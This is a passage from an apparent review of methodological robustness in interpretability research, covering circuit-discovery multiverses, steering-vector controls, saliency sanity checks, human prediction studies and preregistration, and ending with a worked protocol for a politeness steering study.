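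Makou and colleagues attribute the different circuits to redundancy. If either of two connections can do the same job, a search that removes unneeded connections will keep only one, and a small change in wording can determine which. To check that their tests could detect real differences, they trained small models to use a different rule after each of two cues. The tests correctly detected differences in both the structure and function of the circuits.

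The August 2026 paper replies that its own circuits are not interchangeable, because they succeed on different examples. Pairs of circuits agreed on whether an example was right or wrong 60.3% of the time. The paper corrects this for chance with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the circuits' errors were unrelated. Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of examples by chance, which gives a kappa of 0. The measured kappa was 0.015.

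This correction also weakens one of Makou and colleagues' results. Their circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in the four larger models, where average accuracy was between 88% and 96%. Circuits with unrelated errors would agree on about 79% to 92%. Their case therefore depends on the tests of transfer and swapped activations.

The reply also has weaknesses. Accuracy in the August 2026 experiment rose from 51% to 95% as circuits grew, so many of the small circuits may have been too incomplete to carry out any mechanism. Makou and colleagues found that in the larger models, a gradient-based method recovered 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy at sizes where their own method recovered 79% to 99%. Incompleteness can't be the whole explanation, because kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size. But two accurate circuits could share a mechanism and still make different occasional errors, depending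 on which redundant connections each one lost.

Both papers could be right, because Makou and colleagues mainly varied the words and kept the discovery method fixed, while the other experiment varied the method. Testing whether the most accurate circuits from the large grid transfer to one another's examples and have interchangeable activations would be more informative than either agreement figure. Even if these circuits share a mechanism, one analyst reporting "early layers" and another reporting "late layers" would still give a regulator conflicting statements.

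### Which specifications to include

A flip rate counts every disagreement between specifications, even if one of them should not have been used. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (Okubo, 2026) examines this problem in regression analysis. Suppose a researcher estimating the effect of union membership on wages has to decide whether to control for occupation. If occupation influences both union membership and pay, leaving it out biases the estimate. If joining a union leads people into different occupations, controlling for occupation removes part of the effect. A multiverse that includes both options mixes valid and invalid estimates, and a researcher cannot tell from the data alone which are valid.

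Okubo's remedy is to write down each set of causal assumptions as a graph, with arrows from causes to effects. The researcher works out which control variables are valid under each graph, then runs a separate multiverse for each. The variance of all the estimates splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance within graphs + variance between graph averages.

Suppose the estimates are 1.0 and 1.2 under one causal graph and 3.0 and 3.2 under another, with equal weight on both graphs. The variance within each graph is 0.01 and the variance between their averages is 1, so 99% of the total variance comes from the difference between the causal graphs.

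In the union data, the effect was positive and statistically significant under each of six candidate graphs, although the pooled multiverse had made it look fragile, with one in five estimates negative. Under a seventh graph, no choice of controls gave a valid estimate, so the conclusion depends on which graphs the researcher considers plausible. Okubo also reanalysed the claim about hurricanes with feminine names, but that effect was weak and rarely significant under every graph.

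Circuit researchers could similarly group specifications by the question they are used to answer. As Miller and colleagues explain, a circuit found with zero ablation can include the components that recognize that the sentence needs a name. Replacing activations with their average over similar sentences preserves this information, so the circuit includes only the components that choose between names. A flip rate that pools the two methods can count correct answers to different questions as a disagreement. Researchers could instead calculate a separate flip rate for each definition of the task.

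People may still disagree about which specifications are defensible. Okubo describes one such dispute over a multiverse analysis in political science. Auspurg's rules for a justified model kept only 1,152 of the 92,160 specifications. Ganslmeier and Vlandas, who ran the original analysis, replied that what counts as justified is contested. Restricting the grid too much can hide the uncertainty that the analysis is meant to show.

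Linde and colleagues distinguish between treating a multiverse as a distribution of estimates and using it to see which specifications lead to which results. A flip rate alone serves only the first purpose. The flip rates computed with the metric or circuit size held fixed are more useful for the second, because they show where the disagreement comes from.

An average over a grid of settings still depends on which settings the grid includes. Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, trained 10,000 simple classifiers to tell tumours from normal tissue using gene activity, combining 100 strengths of a penalty on large weights with 100 ways of splitting the patients into training and test sets. Strongly and weakly penalized classifiers differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points but relied on different genes. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 in 73 of the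 100 splits for strongly penalized classifiers, but in none for weakly penalized ones.

Bensmail then simulated researchers who each try a range of penalties, average the importance scores and report the top 50 genes. The centre of the range largely determined which single classifier the report most resembled, with a rank correlation of 0.92 across 350 simulated researchers. None of 50 reports based on a conventional range included HMGCS2. Each penalty produces a different classifier, so the reports disagree partly because the models differ, whereas the circuit experiments keep the model fixed and vary only the analysis.

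### Steering and feature visualization

There appears to be no comparable multiverse analysis for steering or feature visualization. Steering researchers often run large grids, but mainly to find a good setting. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) used sweeps of 110 steered runs to test a shortcut for choosing the layer. With vectors averaged over tokens, the shortcut's first choice typically achieved 89% of the best layer's improvement with only five runs. In a multiverse analysis, the researcher would instead report how many of the 110 runs support a claim about the vector.

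Grids can also show when a comparison at one setting is unfair. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) tested three layers and five strengths on Qwen3 models of different sizes, using some concepts to choose the setting and others to measure its effect. The best layer was consistently about 80% of the way through the network, deeper than the layer the researchers had picked by hand, and the best strength varied between models. The researchers concluded that results at a single fixed setting are not comparable across models.

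*Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) comes closer to a multiverse analysis. It pooled 112 combinations of layer, strength, steering mode and sign on an age-bias test to examine whether a published bias score mixes the model's preferences with how often it answers. A measure that separates the two was higher than the published score in all 111 combinations where both were defined. Of the 52 combinations that made the model answer more often, 16 also worsened its preferences.

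The direction of that gap was therefore very stable on this test. But the reported p-value, 3.9 × 10⁻³⁴, is the probability of 111 heads in 111 independent coin tosses, and the results are not independent because the combinations are variations of the same experiment on the same model and type of question. Repeating the whole grid on shuffled data, as Simonsohn and colleagues do, would account for this dependence. The grid also covers only one category of bias.

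For feature visualization, the closest example is *Feature Accentuation* (2024), whose method alters a real photograph to activate a unit more strongly. The paper reports that the effect of the penalty weight depends on the image parameterization and on the layer where the penalty applies. The researchers compared these options by making images at six penalty weights for each one and choosing the most natural-looking result, whereas a multiverse analysis would keep all six. Such an analysis should also cover several networks, because researchers have mostly tuned the usual settings on GoogLeNet, as *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) points out.

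The main practical obstacle is turning images into claims. A person or another model has to describe what each image shows, whereas a short program can list the layers in a circuit. Testing 1,000 specifications on each of 50 units would require 50,000 descriptions and a rule for deciding when two descriptions, such as "fur" and "dog", count as different conclusions.

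## Tests against chance, simple methods and human prediction

A result can stay the same under every setting and still be wrong. An attribution program that ignored the network and marked every edge in a photograph would give the same map whatever the baseline, seed or number of steps. Its flip rate would be 0%, but the map would contain no information about the network. Large random circuits in the August 2026 experiment had the same problem, because they always led to the same claim.

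To detect such errors, which more runs of the same analysis would not reveal, researchers can check what the method produces when there is nothing to find, whether a simpler method does as well, and whether the explanation helps people predict what the network will do.

### Attribution maps from randomized networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether attribution maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random numbers, starting at the output and working backwards, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In another, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. If a map hardly changes when the weights become random, it can't explain what the network learned.

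Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which computes gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map even when every layer was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector.

For integrated gradients, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of a bird remained visible after they randomized several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

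Integrated gradients can produce similar maps for a trained and a randomized network because it multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the baseline is 0. If the average gradients are (1, −2, 2, −3) in the trained network and (3, 1, −2, 3) in the randomized one, the scores are (0, 0, 2, −3) and (0, 0, −2, 3). The nonzero scores have opposite signs but the same absolute values. In real networks the sizes would differ too, but the black pixels would still score zero, so both maps would show the outline of the bright object.

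A researcher could also make the same method pass or fail the test by choosing different images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and compared networks trained to name one or the other with a random network. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of the random network.

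Sarpong and Commey describe randomization checks as necessary but not sufficient. For example, a program that output random noise, using the network's weights as the seed, would pass the weight test. The checks also don't help researchers choose a baseline. Integrated gradients could pass with both a black and a grey baseline, even if the two baselines produce different maps for the trained network.

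### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that didn't correct for multiple tests found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis returns an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. It lists examples from attribution, sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery.

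In the paper's example, the researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of the language model BERT with random weights. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from activations, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probe did better than guessing, probably because even random layers pass on some information about which words the text contains.

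They propose repeating the whole analysis on B randomized copies of the network and calculating

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1).

Every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing on film reviews, but none differed significantly from the 20 randomized copies. When the probes identified parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the copies. The test is weak with only 20 copies. The smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and p rises to 0.095 if a single randomized copy does as well as the trained network.

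Some methods pass this kind of test. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for interpretable features in language models. None of 175 candidates reached the discovery threshold in untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, but 11 did in an untrained Mistral 7B. An unsupervised search of the three untrained models found one feature in total, which was incoherent. These results come from one random initialization per model.

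Researchers can also randomize part of the method instead of the network. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to detect how fine-tuning had changed a model's activations. The change was 15.9 standard deviations away from that expected from differences between training runs. When random directions replaced the autoencoder's learned ones, the figure was 16.4. The detection is therefore sound, but it is not evidence that the learned features matter. The paper tested only one random set of directions.

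Researchers also choose which network to use as the comparison, and a finding could pass the test with one network and fail it with another. Randomizing every weight tests whether training matters at all. Randomizing everything except the word embeddings (the numbers that represent each token at the input) tests whether later layers add anything to the embeddings. *The Dead Salmons* also suggests using partly trained networks.

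The paper calls a comparison with random networks "a low bar" and makes a broader proposal, which is to treat explanations as statistical estimates. The researcher first specifies a set of questions about the network, such as what it would output if a certain component were removed. The researcher also specifies which explanations are allowed, such as circuits, and how to measure errors. The best explanation e is the one with the lowest average error,

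L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer to q from e),

where D measures the size of an error. Researchers can test only some questions on some inputs, so they obtain an estimate of the best explanation and should report its uncertainty.

If several explanations tie for the lowest error, comparing them with random networks may not help the researcher choose between them, because all of them could beat every random network. The proposal lets the researcher choose the questions, the allowed explanations and the error measure, but requires the researcher to state them.

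### Random steering vectors

Adding any large vector to a model's activations may change its behaviour just by disturbing them. Researchers therefore often repeat a steering experiment with a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. In a layer with d activations, the cosine similarity between the two vectors typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d. For 5,000 activations this is about 0.014, so the vectors are almost perpendicular.

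*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) mainly examines how disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" depend on the chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking in a conversation. Maczan also built a mean-difference vector for disclaimers and steered three models by adding or subtracting it, using a random vector of the same length as a control. The random vector had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, but it lowered the disclaimer rate of Qwen2.5 7B by 25 percentage points. Maczan has no confirmed explanation for the drop.

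Adding the disclaimer vector raised Qwen's rate from 40% to 70%, but subtracting it lowered the rate only to 30%, a smaller fall than the random vector caused. Maczan notes that the disclaimer vector moved Qwen in the expected direction and more strongly than the random vector, but the second point is true only of adding it. For Qwen, only the increase is good evidence that the direction matters. A different random vector might have had an unremarkable effect, so researchers should use many.

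Comparing against a random vector instead of no steering can also change how strong an effect looks. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model's stories towards or away from social events. At one strength, a random vector lowered the rate of social events by 6.6 points. Measured against the random vector, steering raised the rate by 23.7 points in one direction and lowered it by 17.8 in the other. Measured against no steering, the same results imply a rise of 17.1 points and a fall of 24.4, so the decrease looks like the larger effect instead of the increase.

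For a fair comparison, a random vector needs the same tuning as the real steering vector. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), vectors for particular languages beat random ones by only 0.2 to 1.3 points on a language-understanding benchmark. The paper attributes the small gap to its search over layers, strengths and token positions, which lets even random vectors adapt to the task. If the researchers had tuned only the language vectors, they could have mistaken gains from the search for an effect of the vectors' directions.

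A direction may be relevant even if it fails to beat random vectors. *CogBias* (2026) compared vectors for reducing cognitive biases with 100 random ones and found no significant difference in any of eight cases. This suggests that much of the improvement came from disturbing the model. But in the case with the largest difference, the learned vector lowered the bias score by 0.116, compared with an average of 0.087 for the random ones. With 50 test samples for each type of bias, the experiment could have missed a real difference of this size.

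Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, for example if one lies mostly in directions that barely affect the output. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) therefore scaled each vector until it changed the model's next-token probabilities on neutral prompts by about the same amount. The paper tested a mean-difference vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less inclined to agree with the user. None of 320 random vectors had as large an average effect.

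They also built 320 control vectors from the same pairs of examples, after randomly swapping which example in each pair counted as positive. Four of these had a larger effect than the real vector, so p was 5/321, or 0.016. This was above the threshold of 0.01 they had set in advance.

This control can produce near-copies of the real vector, although it seems stricter because it changes only the labels. If every pair had the same difference d, any combination of swaps would give a multiple of d, so every nonzero control vector would point along d or directly against it. In the experiment, a quarter of the control vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector. The four that outperformed the real vector all had similarities above 0.8. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting these similarities alongside the p-value.

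None of these controls would detect a flaw in the example texts, such as polite examples that are also longer than the rude ones.

### Steering compared with prompting

Prompting a language model is a simpler way to change its behaviour than steering it. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* using SteerScope, a set of tests they applied to 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. The task was to make answers express a given concept, and a judge model scored how clearly they did so from 0 to 2. They also measured 11 side effects, including losses in fluency, knowledge and mathematics and changes in social bias and refusals, and averaged them into one score.

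For the main prompting method, another language model wrote a short instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put that instruction before each question. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than this prompting method without causing larger side effects on average.

The table shows changes for the smaller model on three of the measures, each on a scale from 0 to 2. A-PSR uses trained vectors at every layer and adapts the strength to each token.

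| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR had a stronger effect than prompting, but its answers were less relevant to the question. The mean-difference vector did worse than prompting on all three measures. Steering can still be useful to someone who wants a stronger effect than the prompt gives and accepts less relevant answers.

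Most steering methods had 14 possible strengths, while prompting had a single setting, so the search favoured steering. The result also doesn't depend much on how the researchers weighted the side effects. They tried a million random sets of weights, and another method beat prompting on both effect and side effects in fewer than 0.2% of them. When they concentrated the weights on a few measures, that share rose to 11% for the smaller model and 8% for the larger one.

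But the comparison leaves other choices untested. Methods that steer a single layer always used layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% of the way through the larger one. Some might have done better at another layer. The task of mentioning a concept on request also suits prompting, and the results might differ for behaviours that a model can't easily produce when asked.

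Yang and colleagues found that both the effect and the side effects generally grew with steering strength. A researcher who tunes the strength on the target behaviour alone will therefore tend to choose a damaging value. In an extreme example from Maczan, subtracting the disclaimer vector lowered the average disclaimer rate from 54% to 40% at strength 2, 5% at strength 3 and 0% at strength 6. Strength 6 is best by this score alone, but every answer at that strength was broken. Adding the vector at strength 6 also gave a rate of 0%.

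A coherence cut-off would exclude strength 6, but it would protect only against loss of coherence. For some tests, Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength using the harmonic mean of its concept, relevance and fluency scores, which is low if any one of them is low. A-PSR beats prompting on this score despite having larger side effects overall, so the choice of score can decide which method wins. One comparison on the smaller model tested 13 methods at their chosen strengths, including prompting and fine-tuning. For 11 of them, answers lost more relevance in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish than in English.

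### Predictions by people

If a feature visualization shows what a unit detects, it should help people predict how the unit responds to new photographs. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on GoogLeNet with images made by the 2017 method. Participants chose which of two photographs activated a unit strongly. They were right 82% of the time after seeing visualizations, 92% after seeing other photographs that strongly activate the unit, and close to 50% without any reference images.

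Some correct answers are lucky guesses. If a participant knows the answer in a fraction k of cases and guesses between two options in the rest, the expected accuracy is (1 + k)/2. Under this simple model, 82% accuracy means knowing the answer 64% of the time, and 92% means knowing it 84% of the time.

The number of images also matters. In a second experiment, participants who saw only one reference image were right 65% of the time with a visualization and 73% with a photograph. Hand-picking units for their interpretable visualizations made little difference, though Borowski and colleagues had ten participants and could have missed a moderate effect.

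They had deliberately made the task easy by using photographs with extreme activations. Two such photographs usually differ in many ways, so a vague idea of what the unit detects may be enough to choose between them. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) instead introduced a task in which the two options were copies of one strongly activating photograph, each with a different part covered. Fel and colleagues later used this task to test MACO.

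Accuracy was 68% with visualizations, 60% with no reference images, and 66% to 67% with photographs and the other kinds of reference image. Always choosing the copy that left the main object more visible would have given 63%. Visualizations therefore helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Accuracy varied widely between units and was close to chance for many.

These experiments used one recipe at fixed settings, and Fel and colleagues' results with MACO suggest that another recipe could have given higher accuracy.

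*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) questions whether tasks with separate photographs measure understanding at all. In one example, participants also see photographs that activate the unit weakly. If these show corn, a participant can reject the option with corn without knowing what the unit detects. The paper's control experiment replaces the strongly activating images with uninformative ones. If the task measured only understanding of the feature, accuracy should then fall to 50%.

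In part of their study of VITAL, Görgün and colleagues asked people to describe visualizations in their own words. This is closer to how researchers use these images than choosing between two photographs, and it avoids the clues that come from such a choice. However, someone then has to decide which descriptions are correct.

Successful prediction also doesn't guarantee the right interpretation. Suppose a unit detects fur, and one regularizer produces an image of fur while another produces a whole dog. People who see either image will correctly predict that a photograph of a dog will activate the unit more than one of a car. To tell the two interpretations apart, the experimenter would have to include a photograph of a fur coat or a hairless dog.

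## Preregistration and robustness checks in practice

Readers can judge how much a conclusion depends on a researcher's choices only if the paper discloses those choices. In a few recent studies, researchers also registered their choices before seeing the results.

### What papers disclose

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten mechanistic interpretability papers to see whether they stated the assumptions behind their causal claims. For example, a researcher who patches an activation and sees the output change usually assumes that the patch did not activate a parallel pathway that is normally inactive.

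One coder rated each paper on four points:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim? | 2 explicitly, 8 by implication |
| Does the paper state the assumptions behind it? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 partly, 4 not at all |
| Does it test whether an assumption is false? | 0 fully, 3 partly, 7 not at all |
| Does it treat a good score on a metric as enough to support the claim? | 5 yes, 3 with caveats, 2 no |

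The two papers that kept metrics and assumptions apart were both critiques of existing methods. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand, so these counts don't show how common the problem is. They also had two people code 30 papers, and again found no dedicated section on assumptions. This adds little evidence, because the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they would not have seen a section in the main text. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (kappa = 0.26).

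Lin and Liu want papers to list their assumptions, say what evidence would count against each one, and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption were false. A paper could do all this without mentioning that its authors tried 20 layers and reported one, so researchers also need to disclose the settings they tried.

Undisclosed differences in method can make findings impossible to compare. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods were too different to compare directly. Lan and colleagues propose continuous review, in which researchers can post critiques, replications and negative results on a shared platform at any time. The community would turn good practices into guidelines,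 and a separate system would trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. These changes could have exposed the conflict earlier, but only if enough people contributed.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) had already called for more testable claims in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, and warned that judging visualizations by eye adds researcher degrees of freedom. They showed how to improve the hypothesis "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function", which can't be refuted because "foundation" has no definite meaning. Their strong version predicts that disabling neurons that respond to curves will lower accuracy on round objects, and that the drop will be larger for more selective neurons. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network spreads the feature over many neurons, in which case disabling the shared direction should do more damage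 than disabling single neurons.

Even the strong version leaves a researcher free to choose how to measure selectivity and what value to give a disabled neuron. Preregistration can specify those choices too.

### Registered predictions and their results

Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, registered a prediction about Gemma 2 2B that turned out to be wrong. Holonomy is the rotation that a pair of reference directions picks up when carried around a small closed loop, in this case through the model's activation space. Richards predicted that loops in a plane spanned by two active sparse autoencoder features would show more holonomy per unit of area than loops in a plane spanned by an active and an inactive feature.

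Richards fixed the analysis in advance and required an increase of at least 25%. The prediction would count as corroborated if the whole 95% confidence interval lay above this threshold, falsified if it lay below, and inconclusive if the interval included the threshold. A fourth verdict, "undefined", covered comparisons that the data could not support. Across 390 text passages, planes with two active features had about a quarter less holonomy (interval 14% to 36% less).

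Without the registration, Richards could have presented the same data as support for a theory that meaningful directions lie in smoother regions, and readers would not have known that the original prediction was the opposite. The registration also kept Richards from forcing an answer on whether holonomy rises steadily from random to mixed to active planes. The random planes were too different in size for a fair comparison, so the verdict was "undefined".

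A weakness of the rule is that "falsified" covers both a missing effect and a reversed one. On the logarithmic scale that Richards used, a 20% decrease is the same size as a 25% increase. The interval includes a 20% decrease, so under a symmetric rule the size of the reversal would have been inconclusive, even though the original prediction clearly failed.

The registration also could not show what caused the difference. Richards built the active planes from the most strongly active usable pair of features, so the result could reflect activation strength rather than meaning. In an analysis labelled as post hoc, a measure of distortion in the transported directions accounted for about 40% of the variation in the difference.

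Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, studied small language models that learn a rule during training, such as continuing "Sue cried because" with "she", and later lose it. They kept a ledger of 42 registered predictions, of which 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 were unscoreable. One failure missed by only 0.008. Both predictions about where the boundary between surviving and lost rules would fall also failed.

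Li and Sreedhar treated a prediction as unscoreable if the measurement or the intervention failed a validity check they had set in advance. In one experiment, they edited the training text to weaken the pronoun rule. At a medium dose, the rule disappeared in all three runs, as predicted, but in two of them the edit also damaged unrelated abilities, so they did not count the result as a success. Researchers need to set such checks before seeing the results because the checks could otherwise become an excuse for discarding failures.

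Li and Sreedhar also registered seven outcomes that would refute a claim, and two of these occurred. One was that adding supporting text to the training data never restored a lost rule. They wondered whether the text had come too late in training, so they registered a dated amendment and then tried adding the text earlier, which did not restore the rule either.

A ledger of predictions makes failures visible, but the pass rate means little because a researcher can raise it by splitting one safe prediction into several. Recording confidence in each prediction beforehand helps, because with enough predictions readers can check whether those made with 80% confidence come true about 80% of the time. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) gave a prior confidence for each of its 14 predictions, of which 7 held, 4 failed and 3 had mixed results.

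Preregistered ranges also need a rule for results that fall just outside them. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) predicted how well steering vectors would make six models perform 12 simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite. It counts six predictions as falsified and six as partially confirmed, although all 12 results were above the predicted range. The researchers had consistently underestimated steering. The most informative failures were two negative controls, tasks on which they expected steering to have little effect. For capitalizing a word, the predicted score was at most 0.05 and the result was 0.473. Without the registration, the researchers could easily have described capitalization as one more task on which steering works.

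These studies show that researchers can register interpretability experiments and will publish the failures. They don't show that registration makes results more reliable on average, since researchers who register may be more careful anyway. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites findings that preregistered psychology studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This is consistent with less selective reporting, but the evidence has a similar limitation.

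### Mistakes that registration cannot detect

*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) describes a registered study that went wrong in several ways. A decompiler turns a compiled program back into readable code, but the original variable names are lost. A language model can suggest new ones, and Asjad wanted to know whether it infers them from the code or remembers them from similar programs.

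The experiment was meant to destroy the information in the existing names and test whether the model's suggestions became worse. But the first version renamed each variable consistently, so a reader could still see which parts of the code used the same variable. This preserved all the information about how values move through the program, yet a full draft reported a result about that information. After an outside reader questioned the draft, Asjad checked the links between uses of the same variable and found that 100% remained. A corrected version of the experiment left 28%, about as many as expected by chance.

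The registered decision rule was also impossible to satisfy. It required p < .05 from a signed-rank test on five pairs, but the smallest possible two-sided p-value, reached when all five differences go in the same direction, is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625. Asjad had also registered a tool for checking whether two programs do the same thing, but had not first tried it on this kind of code. The tool gave an informative answer for 9.2% of pairs, below the registered minimum of 20%, which left three of the six hypotheses untestable. None of the six was confirmed.

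Asjad concludes that registration keeps the data from influencing the answer but cannot reveal that the question is wrong. Repeating the experiment can't reveal this either, because it repeats the same mistake. The remedies are to measure whether an intervention did what it was supposed to do and to ask someone outside the project to read the plan.

Steering studies have the same problem, since registering every setting would not reveal that a politeness vector partly encodes length.

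Asjad also had to repeat part of the study after losing files. The repeat used identical inputs, and every registered verdict stayed the same. But the smallest effect the study could reliably detect rose from 0.039 to 0.056, so the study was less precise than a single run had suggested.

### Planning a steering study

The protocol below applies these lessons to a hypothetical study of whether a mean-difference vector makes a language model's replies more polite, and whether the result depends on the settings.

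The study starts with an exploratory phase, in which the researcher tries prompts, layers and strengths freely and keeps a log. Researchers who use Vaccaro's preregistration template report this history, including how many prompts and which models they tried. Readers need to know it because someone who tested 15 prompts may, without any misconduct, have registered the one that happened to give the expected pattern.

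During exploration, the researcher can also test both judge models on 50 replies that people have already rated for politeness, including some repetitive or broken ones. Running the planned analysis on made-up data shows whether it can produce every verdict, which would have exposed the problem with Asjad's five pairs.

Next, the researcher lists the settings to vary and gives reasons for the options:

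| Setting | Options | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 12, 16, 20 and 24 of 32 | Steering had some effect at these layers during exploration |
| Strength | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 times the average gap between polite and rude activations | The range runs from barely noticeable effects to broken text |
| Source of activations | Last token of the prompt, average over prompt and answer, average over answer only | Published studies use all three |
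| Judge | Two models from different developers | Neither is a recognized standard |

This gives 4 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 120 specifications, which require only 60 steered runs because both judges can score the same replies. The registration should also fix everything else, including the exact model versions, the full text of all prompts, the sampling settings, and what happens if a judge refuses to score a reply. Since the researcher chose the four layers after seeing some results, the claim applies only to those layers.

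The researcher then prepares separate data for each stage: 100 pairs of texts to build the vectors, 100 development prompts for tuning, and 100 confirmatory prompts for the final test. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of arithmetic errors in language models, used a similar division. The study chose layers on discovery data, then registered those layers and a numerical pass mark before testing each model on held-out data. It tested the models in sequence and used lessons from earlier ones to set later pass marks. This is reasonable if disclosed, but a pass mark fixed for all models from the start would have been a stricter test.

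Software can help researchers keep to such a division. In *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of networks that model fluids, the code for later experiments opened the sealed test data only if the registration was in the project's version history and unchanged. A fixed script opened each test set exactly once.

Vectors from different layers can need different strengths to work at all, so the researcher chooses a strength separately for each of the 24 combinations of layer, source and judge. The chosen strength is the one that raises politeness most on the development prompts while keeping coherence at 90% or more of the unsteered level. If no strength meets that threshold, the combination counts as a failure. The researcher then tests each chosen strength on the confirmatory prompts, which are new, to avoid selection bias.

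### The decision rule and controls

The researcher decides in advance what each result will mean. Politeness is scored from 0 to 100, and an increase of less than 5 points is too small to matter. Each specification gets one of four verdicts:

- **Supports:** the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase is above 5 points, and the text is coherent enough.
- **Too small:** the whole interval is below 5 points.
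- **Unclear:** the interval includes 5 points.
- **Broken:** coherence is below the cut-off, whatever the politeness score.

The overall claim passes if at least 22 of the 24 tuned combinations support it. This rule is close to the filability criterion with a 10% tolerance and, like that criterion, needs a comparison with chance.

For that comparison, the researcher replaces the vectors with random ones that have the same lengths and the same angles between them, then repeats the whole procedure, including tuning. With 19 repetitions, the real vectors must produce more supporting combinations than every random set to reach a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05. The researcher also matches the polite and rude examples for length, and compares the vectors with a simpler method, a plain instruction to be polite.

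### Reporting the results

Vaccaro's template requires researchers to report every specification they planned to test. Testing three models and reporting all three is much stronger evidence than testing six and reporting the three that worked. For the politeness study, the researcher would therefore run all 120 specifications on the confirmatory prompts as well. Suppose they give these verdicts:

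| Strength | Supports | Too small | Unclear | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

The claim holds in 78 specifications, a modal share of 65%, and the flip rate is 53%. All the disagreement comes from the weakest and strongest settings, so the result is less fragile than these figures make it look. Between strengths 1 and 2, the vector works with every layer, source and judge.

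Researchers should report results for each setting as well as the overall share, because the same modal share could hide a more serious problem. If the claim held in all 60 specifications with one judge but in only 18 with the other, the total would again be 78, but the conclusion would depend heavily on the judge.

Vaccaro used a grid of 2,430 specifications to test whether an initial number influences language models' later estimates, as it does people's. The grid crossed nine models with different prompts, numbers, questions and rules for outliers. The effects ranged from negative to stronger than those typical of people, so a researcher could have selected three models that all seemed to behave like humans. But each specification used only one of five questions. Most researchers would average over several, which would probably narrow the range.

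When a plan has to change, a useful record of the deviation gives the date, the reason and whether the researcher had seen any confirmatory results. Where possible, the paper reports the results with and without the change. For example, if a developer withdraws one of the two judges halfway through, the researcher can report the remaining judge's 60 specifications as planned and label any replacement judge as a deviation.

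Vaccaro also allows staged plans, in which the researcher registers how early results will affect later steps. For example, the politeness study could include the rule "if fewer than half the combinations have a coherent strength, add a strength of 0.25", and adding that strength would then not count as a deviation from the plan.

The preregistration record should be stored where the researcher cannot alter it. Asjad relied on dates in the project's version history but later rewrote that history to make the author names consistent. Asjad disclosed this and kept the original dates, but a copy in an independent archive is stronger evidence.

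### Feature visualization and attribution

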